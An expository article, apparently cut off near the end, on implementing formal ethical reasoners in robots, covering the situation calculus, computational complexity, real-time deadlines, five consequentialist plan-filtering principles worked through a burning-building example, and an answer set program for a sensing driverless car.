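# Running formal ethical reasoners inside autonomous systems: implementation and computational cost

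## What a formal ethical reasoner is and what it runs on

A formal ethical reasoner is a program that works out, from explicit logical premises, which actions or plans an ethical principle permits. The premises describe the machine's situation, the actions open to it and what each action changes. Such programs belong to machine ethics, a field that combines computer science and moral philosophy to study how autonomous systems could follow ethical rules. In 2006 the philosopher James Moor asked whether a machine could represent ethics explicitly and then operate effectively on that knowledge. Representing ethics is a problem of logic, while operating effectively depends largely on computing time, because a correct verdict is of little use to a robot if it comes too late to act on.

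The reasoner described in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (Limarga, Song and colleagues, 2024) takes an initial situation, a set of admissible plans, and a moral input. An admissible plan is a sequence of actions that the machine can carry out and that reaches an acceptable goal. The moral input is either a number for the goodness of each end state or a list of the conditions that count as harm. The reasoner returns the plans that the chosen principle permits. In the paper's running example, a fire starts in an office building, and a robot can extinguish it, evacuate the employees or call the fire department. If goodness is the number of uninjured employees and the principle is to maximize goodness, the reasoner returns five plans, all of which begin with evacuation. It returns no plans if injury and fire damage both count as harms and the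 principle forbids any harm that some admissible plan avoids.

The reasoner can validly return no plan, whereas a planner (a program that searches for a sequence of actions reaching a goal) would usually recommend one. But even standing still is a choice for the robot in the burning building, so its designers must decide beforehand what it does when no plan passes. They must also supply the goodness values and the list of harms. The reasoner works out what follows from these inputs but cannot detect errors in them.

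Training on data adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit examples or rewards, and no principle need appear in the result. A formal reasoner instead derives its verdict from premises that a person can read and dispute, but somebody has to write all of those premises down.

### The situation calculus

Many of these premises are statements about actions, and the situation calculus is one of the longest-established languages for writing them. It is a version of first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists", for describing worlds that change only through named actions. John McCarthy introduced it in 1963, and Ray Reiter gave it its standard form in the 1990s. A small household example, simplified from one in Brachman and Levesque's *Actions* (2005), uses most of its vocabulary.

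A robot is tidying a living room in which there is a vase. It can perform the actions pickup(x), drop(x) and repair(x), where x is any object. The properties that these actions can change are fluents: Holding(x, s) means that the robot holds x in situation s, and Broken(x, s) means that x is broken in s. The symbol S0 stands for the initial situation, before the robot has done anything, and do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. The term

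do(drop(vase), do(pickup(vase), S0))

therefore reads from the inside outwards: start in S0, pick up the vase, drop it. A precondition axiom states when an action is possible:

Poss(pickup(x), s) ≡ ∀z ¬Holding(z, s) ∧ ¬Heavy(x) ∧ NextTo(x, s)

In words, the robot can pick up x exactly when it is holding nothing, x is not too heavy and the robot is next to x.

A logical reasoner can conclude only what its axioms entail, so it needs axioms for what each action leaves unchanged as well as for what it changes. An axiom stating that dropping a fragile object breaks it does not imply that a falling vase keeps its colour, or that a lamp across the room stays lit. A person would assume both, but the reasoner needs further axioms, called frame axioms, to conclude them. This is the frame problem. With A actions and F fluents, the designer may need about 2 × A × F frame axioms. A modest household with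 50 actions and 200 fluents would need about 20,000, and the reasoner would also have to work through them efficiently.

Reiter's answer was to turn the bookkeeping round and write one axiom for each fluent, listing everything that can change it. The designer first collects all the ways in which any action can make the fluent true, then all the ways in which any action can make it false, and then assumes that the two lists are complete. For the vase this gives a successor state axiom:

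Broken(x, do(a, s)) ≡ (a = drop(x) ∧ Fragile(x)) ∨ (Broken(x, s) ∧ a ≠ repair(x))

After any action a, an object is broken if and only if a was dropping that object and the object is fragile, or the object was already broken and a was not repairing it. Because a ranges over every action the robot has, this axiom also implies that switching on a light breaks nothing. According to Soutchanski's *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (2025), this approach needs F + A axioms, one for each fluent and one for each action's preconditions, instead of 2 × A × F frame axioms. For the household above, that is 250 axioms. The theory also needs on the order of A² statements that differently named actions are different, but these are routine. The axioms stay short because few actions affect any one fluent.

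The assumption of completeness deserves more suspicion in ethics than it usually gets elsewhere. If the designer forgets that slamming a door can shake the vase off its shelf, the theory entails that the vase survives, rather than leaving the outcome uncertain. Every later stage of the reasoning then relies on the false conclusion that no harm occurs.

According to Soutchanski, Reiter's solution is also limited to simple, sequential, deterministic actions without duration, in domains where the designer has spelled out all indirect effects. Brachman and Levesque add that the basic calculus has no hidden outside events and no way of doing two things at once. It therefore can't represent a cat moving through a living room unseen by the robot, or the robot using both arms at the same time. Extensions deal with time and continuous change, but the basic version can't express that a plan takes ten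 minutes, so it can't be used to check whether the plan meets a five-minute deadline.

An action theory is the full set of axioms for a domain. In *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality*, Khan and Soutchanski (2019) include in it the preconditions, the successor state axioms, the facts about the initial situation, the unique names for actions, and a few general axioms about situations that are the same in every domain. Their example is a driverless car whose collision-avoidance system an attacker can corrupt. Turning at an intersection damages the car only if the system is corrupted. Whether turning is harmful, and so its moral weight, depends on earlier events, which the reasoner has to track.

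This is one reason Reiter carefully defined a situation as a history, the sequence of actions performed since the start, and not a snapshot of the world. Limarga and colleagues call the snapshot a "state", the set of fluents that hold in a situation. If the robot drops the vase, repairs it and puts everything else back as it was, its situation differs from that of a robot that never touched the vase, but its state is the same. To distinguish the two robots, a reasoner needs a principle about conduct along the way rather than one that scores end states, and it then has to examine every step of the plan.

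Before an ethical reasoner can usefully assess a plan, it has to work out whether a formula will hold after a given sequence of actions (projection) and whether the sequence can happen at all (checking legality). Brachman and Levesque illustrate projection with a robot that picks up A, picks up B, drops B, repairs B and drops A, and their axioms entail that B is unbroken at the end. Under the precondition for pickup given above, however, a single robot could never carry out the sequence, because its hand is already full at the second step. The reasoner can do projection by rewriting the question backwards towards S0 (regression) or by updating its description of the world forwards (progression).

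### Complexity classes and worst cases

How long such tasks take depends on the size of the input, meaning the number of fluents and actions, the length of the plan, and how much the robot does not know. Complexity theory measures how the computation grows with the input, and counts elementary steps instead of seconds so that the result does not depend on a particular computer. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this growth with a salad bar. If ingredients can clash, so that the taste of a salad is not the sum of its parts, then finding the best salad by brute force means trying every combination, and n ingredients allow 2ⁿ − 1 of them. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take about 34 years to try at one a second. At a billion a second, fifty ingredients would still take 13 days, and each further ten would multiply the time by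 roughly a thousand. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with their length, so a robot with ten actions to choose from at every step has a hundred million plans of eight steps.

Four classes of yes-or-no problem matter for ethical reasoning. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Theorists treat these problems as tractable. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. An example is whether a robot can clear a table in at most twenty steps without breaking anything. If the robot knows all the relevant facts, a plan that does this is the evidence, and a computer can check it quickly even if finding it took a long time.

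For problems in co-NP, a "no" answer has evidence that can be checked quickly. Suppose the robot does not know which cups are fragile and must decide whether a given plan leaves all of them whole in every case. A single case in which a cup breaks proves that the answer is "no". Proving a "yes" seems to require checking every case, and thirty cups of unknown fragility give over a billion cases. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, a robot that may flip a row of n switches only in a certain order can need around 2ⁿ moves to reach the desired setting, but at any moment it has to remember only the n current positions.

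P lies inside both NP and co-NP, which both lie inside PSPACE. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers think no such algorithm exists, which would mean that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. On 3 December 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, described the question as open. AI-written proofs released the month before had separated VP from VNP, two algebraic relatives of P and NP, without settling the original problem. Calling an NP-hard or co-NP-hard task intractable therefore relies on the widely held belief that P and NP differ. The same belief covers PSPACE-hard tasks, because if P differs from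 NP, it also differs from PSPACE.

All these results concern the worst case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines an algorithm's worst-case time for size n as the largest number of steps it takes on any input of that size, so a single slow input can raise the figure. A hardness theorem therefore means that no algorithm will be fast on every input, assuming P ≠ NP, as is widely believed. An engineer can infer very little from it about how long a particular case, such as the vase, will take.

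The standard illustration is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a formula built from true-or-false variables can be made true by some setting of those variables. SAT is NP-complete, yet modern solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables and clauses, as *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) notes, and engineers have used them to help validate parts of an Intel processor. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) attributes this success to practical formulas coming from a narrow and highly regular part of the problem; the same solvers need exponential time on random formulas. It is less clear what that regular structure consists of. The 2017 paper cites a moderate correlation between running time and the degree to which a formula's variables fall into loosely connected clusters. It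 also notes that many specially crafted formulas are very hard to solve despite being far smaller than industrial ones.

That should temper some of the stronger conclusions. Stenseke infers from many intractability and undecidability results that perfect moral machines are impossible. This may well be right for a machine that must find the best answer to every possible question, but it doesn't establish how well a reasoner would perform in one kitchen with forty objects. The good record of SAT solvers doesn't settle that either, because nobody has shown that moral questions in kitchens resemble the formulas used in chip design. Average-case complexity would not help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* report the common observation that worst-case complexity is often the more reliable measure of difficulty unless one makes fairly specific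 assumptions, and it is hard to see how a designer would find out how often different moral emergencies occur in private homes.

Membership in P doesn't guarantee speed either. An algorithm that takes n³ steps of one microsecond each needs one second for n = 100 and almost 17 minutes for n = 1,000.

### Control layers and deadlines

Robot control software commonly runs in layers, and whether a second is a long time depends on the layer. At the bottom, motion control reads the joint positions and forces, computes new motor commands and sends them out at a fixed rate. For a robot arm, this typically happens between a few hundred and a thousand times a second, so each cycle lasts one to several milliseconds. Above it, task execution takes a step such as pickup(vase), breaks it into movements, checks whether the grip holds, and retries or reports a failure. It usually needs to react within tens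 or hundreds of milliseconds. The top layer, deliberation, chooses goals and makes plans when a new decision is needed, which may take a fraction of a second or several minutes. These figures are orders of magnitude, and machines differ a good deal.

An ethical reasoner that uses the situation calculus fits most naturally into the top layer, because it treats each action as a single step. The logic has no situation between s and do(pickup(vase), s), the situation that results from picking up the vase. On the robot, a four-second pickup spans 4,000 cycles of a motion controller running at 1,000 cycles per second, and the vase may start to slip during any of them.

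A deadline is the latest moment a response still counts as on time. In hard real time, a single missed deadline is a failure of the system. For example, a late motor command can make an arm lurch, and a brake command is useless if it arrives after the collision. In soft real time, a late answer loses value but isn't a failure, as when the robot is slow to choose which of two errands to run first. A hard deadline can be a minute long, since neither term means "fast".

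To guarantee a hard deadline, engineers need an upper bound on running time, in seconds on the actual processor, that holds for every possible input. Motion control is easy to bound because the loop does nearly the same arithmetic in every cycle. A reasoner that searches through plans or possible cases is hard to bound, since one more cup of unknown fragility on the table can make its running time jump. Complexity theorems give only growth rates, and a few hundred successful test runs give only the times of those runs, so neither provides the bound. A robot moving at one metre per second travels twenty centimetres during a 200-millisecond ethical check, so the verdict may concern a situation that no longer exists.

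An ethical reasoner in a robot must therefore predict the effects of actions, judge plans, and answer in time. Predicting effects takes time because the reasoner must work out what each action will change and what it will leave unchanged. Judging plans takes longer, since a principle may require comparing a plan with its alternatives or with every case the robot cannot rule out. The overhead, which is the delay that ethical reasoning adds between an event and the machine's response, must stay within the deadline that the layer below imposes.

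## Writing ethical principles as tests on plans

To judge a plan, a program needs the ethical principle written as a test it can apply. Limarga and colleagues define a principle as a function that takes a set of plans Π and the initial situation S0 and returns the plans in Π that the principle permits. Π contains only admissible plans that a planner has already produced, so the function filters plans rather than searching for them.

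The test takes the whole list of plans, instead of one plan at a time, because some principles are comparative. Judging whether a plan does the greatest good requires comparing it with the others, which is also why such principles take a lot of computation to apply.

In the formulas, goodness(π) is the number a person has assigned to the final state of plan π, and harmful(φ) means that the sentence φ, such as "an employee is injured", is on the list of harms. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022), for example, calculates the number by giving each fact a utility and adding up the utilities of all the facts that hold in the final state. With −10 for each injured employee and −3 for a damaged building, a plan that ends with two injuries and a damaged building scores −23. Adding assumes that a fact's utility doesn't depend on which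 other facts hold. A designer who thinks two blocked exits are far more than twice as bad as one must add a separate fact for the combination.

### The five principles

Utilitarianism permits the plans with the greatest goodness:

{π ∈ Π : goodness(π) ≥ goodness(π′) for every π′ ∈ Π}

In words, π is permissible if no plan on the list ends in a better state. Several plans can tie for first place.

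Hedonism requires an improvement, not a maximum:

{π ∈ Π : goodness(π) > goodness(∅)}

Here ∅ is the empty plan, in which the robot does nothing, so goodness(∅) is the goodness of S0. The principle permits any plan that leaves the world better than it was at the start, even if the gain is tiny and other plans are much better. Despite the principle's name, its formula is no more about pleasure than the utilitarian one is.

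The "no new harm" principle uses the list of harms:

{π ∈ Π : for every harmful φ that is false in S0, φ is false after π, or φ is true after every π′ ∈ Π}

A plan is permissible if it introduces no new harm, except harms that every plan on the list leads to. Without the exception, a single unavoidable injury would rule out every plan. The principle permits a robot to walk past a drowning child, because the child was already drowning at the start.

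"Remove harm" covers the opposite case:

{π ∈ Π : for every harmful φ that is true in S0, φ is false after π, or φ is true after every π′ ∈ Π}

The robot must end every harm it finds, unless that harm persists under every plan. It has to pull the child out of the water, but the formula allows it to injure a bystander on the way.

Harm avoidance drops the condition about S0:

{π ∈ Π : for every harmful φ, φ is false after π, or φ is true after every π′ ∈ Π}

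A plan passes this test exactly when it passes both of the previous two, since every harm is either present at the start or not. Limarga and colleagues compare the test to Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

### The burning building

The robot in the burning building has three actions: extg (extinguish the fire), evac (evacuate) and call. Employees suffer injuries unless the robot evacuates them immediately, and the damage to the building grows while the fire burns. If the robot uses each action at most once, it has fifteen plans, five beginning with each action.

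When the utility includes a value for putting out the fire as well as the number of uninjured employees, the utilitarian answer changes from the five plans that begin with evac to [evac, extg], [evac, extg, call], [extg, evac] and [extg, evac, call]. The robot must now do both jobs without making a call in between, but it may do them in either order. People get hurt if it extinguishes the fire first, and the building burns for longer if it evacuates first. The tie is hard to defend because it arises only because the chosen numbers happen to give these two losses equal weight. A slightly larger penalty for injury would leave only the plans that start with the evacuation.

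Hedonism permits nothing under either set of values. If only uninjured employees count, this is because nobody is hurt in S0, so no plan can end with more uninjured employees than there were at the start. The formula compares each plan with S0, whereas a person would compare it with what happens if the robot stands still. The formula does this because nothing changes without an action in the basic situation calculus, so the empty plan leaves everyone unhurt inside a burning building.

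For the three principles about harm, the answer depends on which facts the designer lists as harmful:

| Listed as harmful | No new harm | Remove harm | Harm avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | plans starting with evac | all plans | plans starting with evac |
| Fire damage | all plans | plans starting with extg | plans starting with extg |
| Both | plans starting with evac | plans starting with extg | none |

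Injury is absent in S0, so only the ban on new harm applies to it. In the example, fire damage is present from the start, and only plans that begin with extg remove it. When injury and fire damage are both listed as harms, harm avoidance permits no plan. No plan avoids both, but the exception for unavoidable harms applies to each harm separately. Some plan avoids injury and another avoids damage, so neither harm counts as unavoidable.

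### Checking the formulas against properties

Calling a formula utilitarianism doesn't ensure that it captures the principle, so Limarga and colleagues checked each of their formulas against fifteen properties. Eight come from ethics and seven from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

All five principles satisfy six of the properties. One of the six is consequential equivalence, which requires the same verdict for any two plans that end in the same state. It is the hallmark of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results, and it means that none of the five can distinguish the robot that broke and repaired the vase from the one that never touched it. The other shared properties (iteration, cut, Chernoff, Sen and Arrow) concern consistency when the list of plans changes. Chernoff, for instance,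 requires a permissible plan to stay permissible when other plans drop off the list. The remaining nine properties separate the principles:

| Property | Utilitarianism | Hedonism | No new harm | Remove harm | Harm avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal welfare: no available plan is better than a permitted one | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Aggregationism: if a plan is permitted, so is every plan at least as good | yes | yes | no | no | no |
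| Independence: a plan's permission does not depend on the alternatives | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Beneficence: every permitted plan improves on the start | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Positive responsibility: plans that make the same new facts true get the same verdict | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Negative responsibility: plans that preserve the same old facts get the same verdict | no | no | no | yes | no |
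| Harmlessness: if a plan is permitted, so is any plan that adds no harm to those it ends with | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Consistency preservation: if there are any plans, at least one is permitted | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Aizerman: deleting forbidden plans never makes another forbidden plan permissible | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The theorem in the paper lists only four properties for hedonism, but the summary table correctly lists ten. Hedonism tests each plan against a fixed threshold, so adding or removing other plans can't change whether that plan passes, and all the consistency properties follow.

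Passing these checks is weaker evidence than it may seem. Beneficence nearly repeats the formula for hedonism, so hedonism was likely to pass it. Limarga and colleagues also point out that they have no representation result, meaning a theorem that a given set of properties picks out exactly one principle. Without one, quite different functions might pass the same tests.

Because the Aizerman property fails, a robot can gain permissible plans when its equipment breaks. If injury and fire damage are both on the list of harms, a robot with a working extinguisher has no permissible plan. If the extinguisher breaks, no remaining plan can prevent the fire damage, so that harm becomes unavoidable, and harm avoidance now permits [evac] and [evac, call].

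### When no plan passes

Of the five principles, only utilitarianism satisfies consistency preservation. It scores each plan with a number, and any finite, non-empty list of numbers has a largest member, so it always permits at least one plan, even if every plan is terrible. A machine that uses any of the other four principles needs a rule for what to do when no plan is permitted.

Philosophers call a situation in which no option is permissible a true moral dilemma. According to *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019), consequentialist theories normally rule out such dilemmas, but four of these five consequentialist formulas allow them. The paper does not address what to do in a dilemma, though a robot in a burning building would have to decide.

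*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) normally defines an action as permissible if every way events might unfold afterwards is acceptable. If no action qualifies, the definition permits the one with the highest total probability of an acceptable outcome. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, describe a reasoner written in C that instead reports when no action is admissible or when two actions tie. After a tie, a higher layer of the system can ask a person or decide on non-ethical grounds. Asking a person would also be suitable when no action is admissible, provided the person can reply in time.

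When harm avoidance returns no plan, the fallback rule determines the moral choice. In the burning building, a robot that falls back on "no new harm" evacuates the employees, while one that falls back on "remove harm" heads for the fire.

### Knowledge and the sensing car

All these tests assume that the robot knows the outcome of each plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that many ethical debates also centre on cases in which the agent has perfect information, such as a trolley that will certainly kill either one person or five.

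Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic reasoning for machine ethics with situation calculus*, drop the assumption. They build on an account of knowledge by Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque, which adds a fluent K to the situation calculus. K(s′, s) means that in situation s the agent cannot rule out s′ as the actual situation, and s′ is then accessible from s. An agent knows φ if φ holds in every accessible situation:

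Know(φ, s) ≡ ∀s′ (K(s′, s) → φ(s′))

If a robot cannot rule out that a cup is fragile, it does not know that the cup would survive a fall, even if the cup is made of steel. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022) gives two usual constraints on K. K is reflexive in the initial situation: the actual situation is always among the accessible ones, so whatever the agent knows is true. K is also Euclidean (any two situations accessible from a third are accessible from each other), so the agent knows what it does and doesn't know.

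Since actions can change what an agent knows, K has a successor state axiom like any other fluent. Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues, in *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, give a version that amounts to this:

K(s″, do(a, s)) ≡ ∃s′ (K(s′, s) ∧ s″ = do(a, s′) ∧ (SF(a, s′) ≡ SF(a, s)))

SF(a, s) is true if the sensor for action a gives a positive reading in s. After the agent performs a in s, the accessible situations are the results of performing a in each previously accessible situation where the sensor would give the same reading as in s.

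Pagnucco and colleagues apply this to a driverless car that cannot stop in time for a pedestrian directly ahead. The car can go straight on, which kills the pedestrian, or swerve left into a side road, where two people are crossing that the car has not detected. Before it does either, it can perform a sensing action, sense-left.

Suppose the car considers only two initial situations possible: S0, the actual one, with two people in the side road, and S1, in which the side road is empty. Swerving kills two people in S0 and nobody in S1, so the car does not know whether swerving is better or worse than going straight. It then performs sense-left and gets a positive reading. It would not have got that reading in S1, so do(sense-left, S1) is no longer accessible. In the only situation still accessible, swerving kills two people and going straight kills one, so the car knows that going straight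 kills fewer people. If the side road had been empty, the same check would have allowed the car to swerve and kill nobody.

The best course is therefore to look and then decide, which is not a fixed sequence of actions. Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues (2000) point out more generally that agents who must acquire information while acting need plans with at least conditional branches. The list Π would then hold small programs, such as "sense left; if the road is clear, swerve; otherwise go straight".

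Looking also takes no time in the example, although a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about seven metres in the half second a look might take.

The definition of knowledge creates a less obvious danger. If the sensor readings contradict every situation that the agent considered possible, no accessible situations remain, and every sentence is trivially true in all of them. The car would then "know" both that swerving harms nobody and that it kills two people. Reflexivity prevents this in theory, because the actual situation always agrees with its own sensor readings, but it doesn't help if the designer leaves the actual situation out of the initial description. Shapiro and colleagues note that, in Scherl and Levesque's account, an agent cannot consistently accept information that contradicts its earlier beliefs. They instead rank situations by plausibility and define belief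 as truth in the most plausible accessible ones. If a surprising reading eliminates those situations, less plausible ones take their place.

### Outcomes, sequences and duties

Pagnucco and colleagues propose two consequentialist ways of judging plans using what the agent knows, and implement their approach in answer set programming. The first compares only final outcomes. A plan must be executable, achieve the goal and lead to an outcome morally no less desirable than the alternatives. The second compares all the sequences of actions that lead to the goal. This could in principle distinguish a car that checked the side road before swerving from one that did not, even if both end in the same state.

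In their framework, the agent must follow the duties it knows it has, and it chooses among the plans that comply by comparing their consequences. A household robot with a duty to stay out of a bedroom would therefore carry the laundry the long way round, even if cutting through the bedroom had slightly better results.

However, tying duties to knowledge lets a robot avoid a duty by not finding out whether it applies. Suppose a robot has a duty to help anyone who is injured, and it finds a person lying on the floor. If it can't rule out that the person is asleep, it doesn't know that it has a duty to help, and it can stay ignorant by not checking. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a separate duty to check whether the person is injured.

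Duties can also be defined using the same kind of formalism as knowledge. In *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026) introduce a second accessibility relation, O, and call a sentence obligatory if it is true in every situation that O makes accessible. In their example, unlocking a door creates an obligation to get it locked again, which lasts until something explicitly ends it. This differs from sensing, because looking at a door tells the agent whether it is locked, while an obligation always requires a particular outcome. Unlike the knowledge relation K, O is not reflexive, because people and robots often fail to do what they should. Other researchers attach obligations to whole programs in the robot programming language Golog.

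### Choosing without knowing

Sometimes the car has no time to look, so it doesn't know whether it is in S0 or S1. Going straight kills one person in either state, while swerving kills two in S0 and none in S1. If utilitarianism requires a plan that the car knows to be at least as good as every other, then even utilitarianism permits neither plan, because swerving is worse in S0 and going straight is worse in S1.

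To avoid this, a designer needs a rule for combining the outcomes in different accessible situations into one verdict. Game theorists have studied such rules since at least the middle of the last century as ways of playing against nature, an opponent with no aims of its own. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared several of them by their axioms. Four classical rules give three different verdicts on the car:

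- Abraham Wald's maximin rule ranks options by their worst outcomes, as *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains. The worst outcome is one death for going straight and two for swerving, so the car goes straight.
- Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule treats all the accessible situations as equally likely. Both options then average one death, and the car may do either.
- Leonid Hurwicz's rule mixes the best and worst outcomes using a coefficient of optimism, α, between 0 and 1. Swerving scores 2(1 − α) deaths against one for going straight, so the car swerves if α is above one half.
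- Leonard Savage's rule minimizes the greatest possible regret, the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same situation. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend it for elected officials who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. The greatest regret is one death for either option, so again the car may do either.

Members of the group behind the sensing car have since combined four strategies from game theory with three approaches to machine ethics. They found that the choice of strategy changes which actions are permissible, and that a strategy can be volatile in one situation and robust in others. This can happen with the car if the designer splits S1 into two situations, one with a wet side road and one with a dry one, both empty. Under Laplace's rule, swerving now averages two thirds of a death, so the car swerves. The split changes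 the number of situations in the description but nothing relevant to anyone's safety. The other three rules give the same verdicts as before.

If there is time to look, the plan "sense left, then choose" leads to no deaths in S1 and one in S0. It does at least as well as either alternative in both situations, and Laplace's and Savage's rules select it. Maximin ranks looking and driving on equally because the worst case for each is one death, so a designer who adopted maximin out of caution would have a car that need not check the side road.

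### Where the values come from

An obvious objection is that the goodness numbers are arbitrary. Limarga and colleagues raise it when they ask when it would be acceptable to let someone get injured to prevent severe damage to a building. One of their answers is to rank the values instead of adding them, so nobody has to decide how much building damage would justify an injury. The robot applies the safety value first, then applies the value for saving the building only to the remaining plans. In the burning building example, this leaves [evac, extg] and [evac, extg, call].

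The reasoner that Drechsler and Plump describe works similarly. In their example, protecting life has priority 100, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. The numbers only set the order, so 100 does not mean twice as important as 50. The program compares two actions at the highest priority level where they differ. If an attacker asks where somebody is, and the truth would endanger that person's life, the program ranks lying above telling the truth, without a special exception to truthfulness.

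Ranking removes the need for an exchange rate between levels, but then no amount of harm at a lower level can outweigh any harm at a higher one. A single sprained ankle counts for more than the loss of the entire building. Drechsler and Plump also still use arithmetic within each level, where they count the properties that an action violates, so two violations outweigh one whatever they are.

When outcomes are uncertain, almost every action carries some small risk to life. If any such risk counts, the top level of the ranking decides nearly everything. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) acknowledges that uncertainty makes ranked constraints substantially harder to apply, though not impossible if the surrounding system can handle a transition to a safe state. It is unclear what would count as a safe state for a robot in a burning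 building.

The other answer from Limarga and colleagues is the list of harms, which needs neither numbers nor a complete ranking of states. But a sentence is either harmful or not, so a bruise counts the same as a death if both are on the list. They leave degrees of harm to future work. The number of people harmed can also be lost, since "An employee is injured" is true whether one employee is hurt or forty are. The designer could list an injury to each employee separately, but the problem of conflicting harms returns: if the robot can reach either of two people but not both, each injury is avoidable on its own, so no plan passes.

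Somebody also has to write the list or choose the ranks. *Principles2Plan* (2025) presents a prototype in which a person and a language model together turn abstract principles, such as beneficence, into concrete rules for a planner. This may well save labour, and people can still inspect the rules. But if two hospitals rank privacy and the prevention of harm differently, the same reasoner could give them opposite verdicts on the same case while working correctly in both.

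## Turning the axioms into a running program

A formula such as the one for utilitarianism defines which plans are permissible but not how to find them. To get an answer, a designer has to pass the formula and the action theory to an engine such as a solver, an interpreter or a theorem prover. Pagnucco and colleagues chose a solver for answer set programming (ASP), and their sensing car example is small enough to follow from axioms to verdict.

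### The sensing car as an answer set program

An ASP program consists of rules of the form "head if body". *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019) explains that the head must be true whenever the plain conditions in the body are true and it is safe to assume that the negated ones are false. A rule without a body is a fact, and one without a head is a constraint, which forbids the conditions in its body from all being true at once. The solver looks for answer sets, which are sets of statements that satisfy every rule and contain nothing the rules don't support. A program can have several answer sets or none. For planning, the designer writes the rules so that each answer set describes one plan and its consequences.

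Pagnucco and colleagues first encode what the agent knows at the start, then the preconditions and successor state axioms, and finally the goal and the goodness function. The program below illustrates these three parts in the input language of the solver clingo, but it is not their code. In the program, `:-` means "if", capital letters are variables, and everything after `%` is a comment.

```
% 1. What the car knows at the start
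world(s0;s1).                  % situations it cannot rule out
actual(s0).                    % the true one
people(s0,2).  people(s1,0).   % people in the side road
k(W,0) :- world(W).            % both are accessible at time 0

% 2. Preconditions and effects
time(0..1).                    % room for two actions
action(senseLeft;straight;swerve).
{ occurs(A,T) : action(A) } = 1 :- time(T), not past(T).

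past(T+1) :- occurs(straight,T).    % the car passes the junction
past(T+1) :- occurs(swerve,T).
past(T+1) :- past(T), time(T).      % and stays past it

dead(W,1) :- occurs(straight,T), world(W).
dead(W,N) :- occurs(swerve,T), people(W,N).

positive(W) :- people(W,N), N > 0.  % the sensor would detect people
agrees(W) :- positive(W), actual(V), positive(V).
agrees(W) :- world(W), not positive(W), actual(V), not positive(V).
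k(W,T+1) :- k(W,T), occurs(senseLeft,T), agrees(W).
k(W,T+1) :- k(W,T), time(T), not occurs(senseLeft,T).

% 3. Goal and goodness
:- not past(2).                % reject plans that never get past
#minimize { 1,I : k(W,2), dead(W,D), I = 1..D }.
```

The line with braces is a choice rule that makes exactly one action occur at each step while the junction is still ahead, so `not past(T)` acts as the precondition for all three actions. The next three lines are the successor state axiom for `past`: two give the ways it can become true, and one keeps it true.

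A successor state axiom needs "if and only if", but these rules only contain "if". The "only if" comes from the definition of an answer set. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) explains that every statement in an answer set is the head of some rule whose body holds. The assumption that the designer has listed every cause is therefore built into the language.

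The solver begins by replacing the variables with constants, a step called grounding. The rule for deaths after swerving becomes four rules, one for each combination of two times and two situations. The solver then searches the resulting program, whose size can itself become a problem. The limit of two time steps keeps the search finite. *Autonomous Task Completion Based on Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* (2025), which plans household tasks with a different kind of ASP engine, found that a naive treatment of time produced programs that looped forever. Leaving the times out of the facts that describe the household solved this, though computation time remained the main limitation.

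For the car, the choice rule allows five sequences: going straight, swerving, and looking followed by any of the three actions. The constraint in part 3 rejects looking twice, because the car would still be in front of the junction at time 2. Each of the other four sequences gives an answer set, and the last line ranks these sets. It adds 1 for the first death in an accessible situation and 1 for the second, counting each once no matter how many situations contain it. The total is the number of deaths in the worst accessible situation, so the program applies Wald's maximin rule.

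| Plan | Score if the side road is occupied (`actual(s0)`) | Score if it is empty (`actual(s1)`) |
|---|---|---|
| straight | 1 | 1 |
| swerve | 2 | 2 |
| senseLeft, straight | 1 | 1 |
| senseLeft, swerve | 2 | 0 |

When two people are in the side road, "go straight" and "look, then go straight" are both optimal plans. The solver reports only one of them by default, so a designer who wants all the permissible plans has to request every optimal answer. When the side road is empty, "look, then swerve" is the only optimal plan.

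The modeller supplies the fact `actual(s0)`, but the car doesn't have it when it starts planning. A real car could run the program once for each possible reading and join the results into a branching plan, or it could take the reading first and run the program again with that reading filled in. The first option needs a run for every combination of readings, which is 1,024 runs for ten independent yes-or-no sensors.

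The ranking line is also easy to get wrong. A simpler version would add up the deaths across all accessible situations:

`#minimize { D,W : k(W,2), dead(W,D) }.`

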